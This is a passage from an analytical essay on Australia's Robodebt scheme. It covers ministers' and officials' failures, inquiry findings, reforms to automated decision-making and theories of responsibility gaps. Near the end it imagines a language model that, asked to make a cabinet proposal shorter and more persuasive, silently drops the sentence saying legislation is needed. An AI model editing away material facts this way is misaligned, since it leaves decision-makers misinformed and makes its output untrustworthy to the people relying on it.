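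Later ministers had opportunities to stop the scheme. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the finding that Alan Tudge, the human services minister, knew the scheme was issuing inaccurate notices. During 2016 his officials had briefed him on the scheme's success and left out their staff's concerns. But in January 2017 he learned that a long-serving benefits worker had described the problems to a journalist. Within 15 minutes he dictated a response that did not mention incorrect debts. The Goulburn Post reported the inquiry's finding that Christian Porter, then the social services minister, should at least have told his department to show him any legal advice it held. Stuart Robert, the minister when the scheme collapsed in 2019, told the inquiry that he had defended it in public despite private doubts because ministers must support cabinet decisions.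 Holmes did not accept that this justified statements Robert had reason to think untrue.

The ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, might have ended the scheme in 2017. Social Services gave him new advice from an in-house lawyer that supported averaging "as a last resort". When he pressed for the earlier advice, senior officials supplied it but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process. The ombudsman relied on what the departments told him and reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. The departments could then cite his report in support of the scheme, and ministers cited it against their critics.

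Members of an appeals tribunal found that averaging income did not prove a debt. Human Services corrected those individual cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier to do because the tribunal did not publish the decisions. In 2018 a law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, and the department never asked for a final version.

### What two inquiries made of the minister

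Holmes concluded in 2023 that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled. He had signed a document warning that the plan needed legislation, and less than five weeks later he took cabinet a proposal stating that no legislation was needed. Holmes thought he should have asked why the position had changed.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found instead that Morrison had not been corrupt or dishonest and had no reason to suspect the proposal was misleading. The proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio in that budget. The cabinet committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, and its members worked mainly from summaries by the finance department. Ministers treated a department head's signature as a "warranty" that officials had resolved any legal problems.

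This account makes a persuasive case that the minister was honest, which was the question the anti-corruption investigators had to answer. It makes a weaker case that he was careful, because a minister who has just signed a warning has more reason than his colleagues to notice that it has disappeared. But asking about the missing warning might not have helped, because the investigators thought the head of Social Services would probably have replied that his department now understood the plan better and was satisfied that it was legal. They believed a competent independent legal opinion would very likely have stopped the scheme in its original form.

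Two officials were found to have engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services misled Social Services in February 2015 by telling its officials that the revised plan would not use averaging. Serena Wilson of Social Services misled the ombudsman two years later. Hobbes thought that someone who asks for advice cannot fairly blame the adviser, but that rule hardly protects an official who deliberately gives false information.

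Both officials had already retired, and neither will face prosecution as a result, because key admissions they made to the investigators are inadmissible in a criminal trial. ACOSS (2026), which represents welfare organisations, said the findings would be devastating for the people harmed. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that a separate disciplinary inquiry found 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times. Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services, whom the anti-corruption investigators cleared of corruption, committed 12 of those breaches.

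### What has changed in the law

The government has implemented most of the inquiry's recommendations on cabinet papers. A budget proposal must now state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on the point. This rule would have made it much harder to drop the warning in 2015, because Human Services would have had to attach the advice from Social Services or openly dispute it.

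Progress on automated decisions has been slower. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended considering a consistent legal framework, with a clear route to review, plain explanations and rules that independent experts could inspect. It also proposed a body to audit the systems. The government consulted on a framework between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), but had not legislated for one by September 2026. The independent MP Kate Chaney then introduced her own bill to require transparency, human oversight and review. She acknowledges on her website (Kate Chaney MP, 2026) that the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still working on its own version.

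Meanwhile, the government proposed more automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme. Barlow reports in *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented expansion of automated government decision-making* that the bill would allow automation of decisions that require discretion, evaluation or even a state of mind, which the judges in Pintarich found missing from a computer-generated letter. Santow and Sacher (2026) argue that the bill has too few safeguards and should specify which decisions are safe to automate. In aged care, by contrast, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a bill to ensure that human assessors can override a tool that classifies people's needs. Only the upper house had passed it at the time.

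If parliament had approved averaging in 2015, the shop worker would have legally owed A$6,435 despite never having been overpaid. Requiring legislation would still have helped, because ministers would have had to explain averaging in public. Holmes thought such a bill, which would have changed people's entitlements retrospectively, would certainly have met opposition.

### Was there a responsibility gap?

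The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. The maker of an ordinary machine meets this condition, and so does an operator who has been told how to use it. But a machine that keeps learning in use may behave in ways that neither could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

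Robodebt does not fit this description, because its rule was fixed and anyone with a calculator could have predicted what it would do to the shop worker. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the problem into parts, some of which can arise even with simple technology:

| Gap | What is missing | In Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
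| **Culpability** | Anyone whom it would be fair to blame | Several people knew enough to deserve blame, though few suffered consequences |
| **Moral accountability** | People who can explain the system's behaviour to those it affects | Debt notices did not show how the department had calculated the sum |
| **Public accountability** | Officials who can explain it to parliament, courts or watchdogs | Officials could have explained it but misled the ombudsman |
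| **Active responsibility** | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and willing to fulfil it | Senior staff concentrated on savings, and lawyers' warnings did not reach cabinet |

Only the gap in active responsibility clearly existed before the harm began. The people who understood the legal problem were often not the people who could stop the scheme. The tracing condition for meaningful human control is meant to expose this division. The arithmetic was simple, so the failures to explain came from choices about what to tell people.

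The political theorist Dennis Thompson's "problem of many hands" (1980) fits the case better than Matthias's theory does, and it applies even when no machine is involved. Thompson observed that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Blaming whoever is at the top can punish someone who could not have known, while collective blame condemns even people who objected, such as the Social Services official who strongly advised against Robodebt in January 2015. Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them.

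Even with thousands of documents, it is difficult to establish what officials believed. Holmes found it incredible that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan no longer needed legislation, but the anti-corruption investigators decided that two Social Services officials had sincerely come to believe this. The two officials either made a bad mistake about the law or helped to deceive cabinet. How much they are to blame depends heavily on which they did, although the effect on the shop worker is the same.

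The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a human operator with little control takes the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which public attention centred on the pilots' errors more than on how automation had shaped their work.

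The staff who answered calls about Robodebt were in a similar position. According to a whistleblower, they were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people had already provided. But the inquiries blamed senior officials and ministers, not the staff. Recipients came closer to being blamed while the scheme was running, because the department defended averaging by saying it used the method only when customers had failed to provide information. Elish was writing about operators, so applying her idea to recipients stretches it, but they too had little control and took the blame for a faulty design.

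Sceptics reply that the supposed gap in responsibility is just a failure to assign it. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether anyone is responsible for a complex machine depends on the arrangements people make, not on the machine's complexity. In *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy*, a November 2026 opinion article in The Point, Bill Browne writes that humans decided on Robodebt and data-matching made it possible. The evidence from 2014 and 2015 strongly supports the sceptics. Still, the woman who faced a demand for A$6,435 in 2016 could not get an answer from any of the people responsible, and inquiries that identified them years later were little help to her.

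### If the adviser had been a learning system

Browne also points out that even an early version of ChatGPT could spot the flaw in averaging, so a minister with a good AI adviser might have been better informed than Morrison was. But the March proposal did not mention averaging, so an adviser given only that document could not have criticised the method. If it had also seen the February minute, it could have asked why the need for legislation had disappeared.

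A learning system could also make a mistake that is much harder to see than Robodebt's. Suppose the department had trained a model on its old reviews to predict which discrepancies were real overpayments. Officers had chosen those files because they looked the most suspicious. If 80 per cent of them contained an overpayment, but only 30 per cent of all discrepancies did, the model's advice to the minister might put the number of overpayments among the 866,857 discrepancies in the original plan at about 693,000, when the true figure would be about 260,000.

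No lawyer could find that error by reading the Social Security Act, and the model might contain no rule as easy to state as "divide by 26". But a statistician who knew how officers had chosen the files should have foreseen it, and a check on a few hundred randomly selected cases would have revealed it. If nobody made the check, the fault is ordinary carelessness. Matthias's gap remains only where people tested the system properly and it still caused harm that they could not reasonably have predicted. Medicines sometimes cause such harm too, and a government can still explain what happened and compensate the patients when nobody is to blame.

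Language models create a further difficulty when officials use them to write. Investigators could find that Withnell had engaged in corrupt conduct because he knew averaging was central to the plan and said otherwise. If an official had instead asked a model to make the cabinet proposal shorter and more persuasive, and it had cut the sentence about legislation, cabinet would have been just as badly informed, but nobody would have lied. The official would be at fault for failing to check the new version against the old one, which is a much less serious charge.

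### Making the minister liable for everything

Governments could avoid these disputes about who knew what by holding the minister liable for all harm from automated systems, even when the minister was not at fault. Westminster convention already makes ministers account to parliament for mistakes that were not their fault. A stricter rule might require them to resign over such mistakes.

The best argument for strict liability is that a minister would gain nothing by staying ignorant. It would have given Porter a strong reason to ask for the legal advice, and Morrison a strong reason to insist on an independent opinion before he took the plan to cabinet. It would therefore help with the active responsibility gap, which mattered most before the scheme began.

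But the rule would often punish the wrong minister. Morrison approved the plan in 2015, Tudge defended it in 2017 and Robert was in office when it collapsed. If the minister in office at the collapse had to resign, only Robert would have gone. By the time Holmes reported in 2023, their party had lost power, so none of them was still a minister. Making ministers personally liable would not work either, because no minister could repay A$746 million. The state has to pay it with taxpayers' money.

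Strict liability could also encourage concealment. If ministers will lose office however carefully they acted, they have less reason to admit a problem early, and officials who gave false advice may escape attention once the minister has gone. In 2017 ministers were already defending the scheme when they should have been investigating it.

A strict duty to explain and repair would be more useful than strict blame. Whoever held the office would have to disclose how the system worked, suspend it if they could not show that it was lawful, and return money the government should not have taken. Investigators could then judge ministers, officials and suppliers separately, by what each had known and done. In January 2017, when the press was reporting many demonstrably wrong debts, Tudge would have had to produce the legal basis for averaging. The only advice his officials could have found was the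 2014 opinion that averaging might be inconsistent with the Act.
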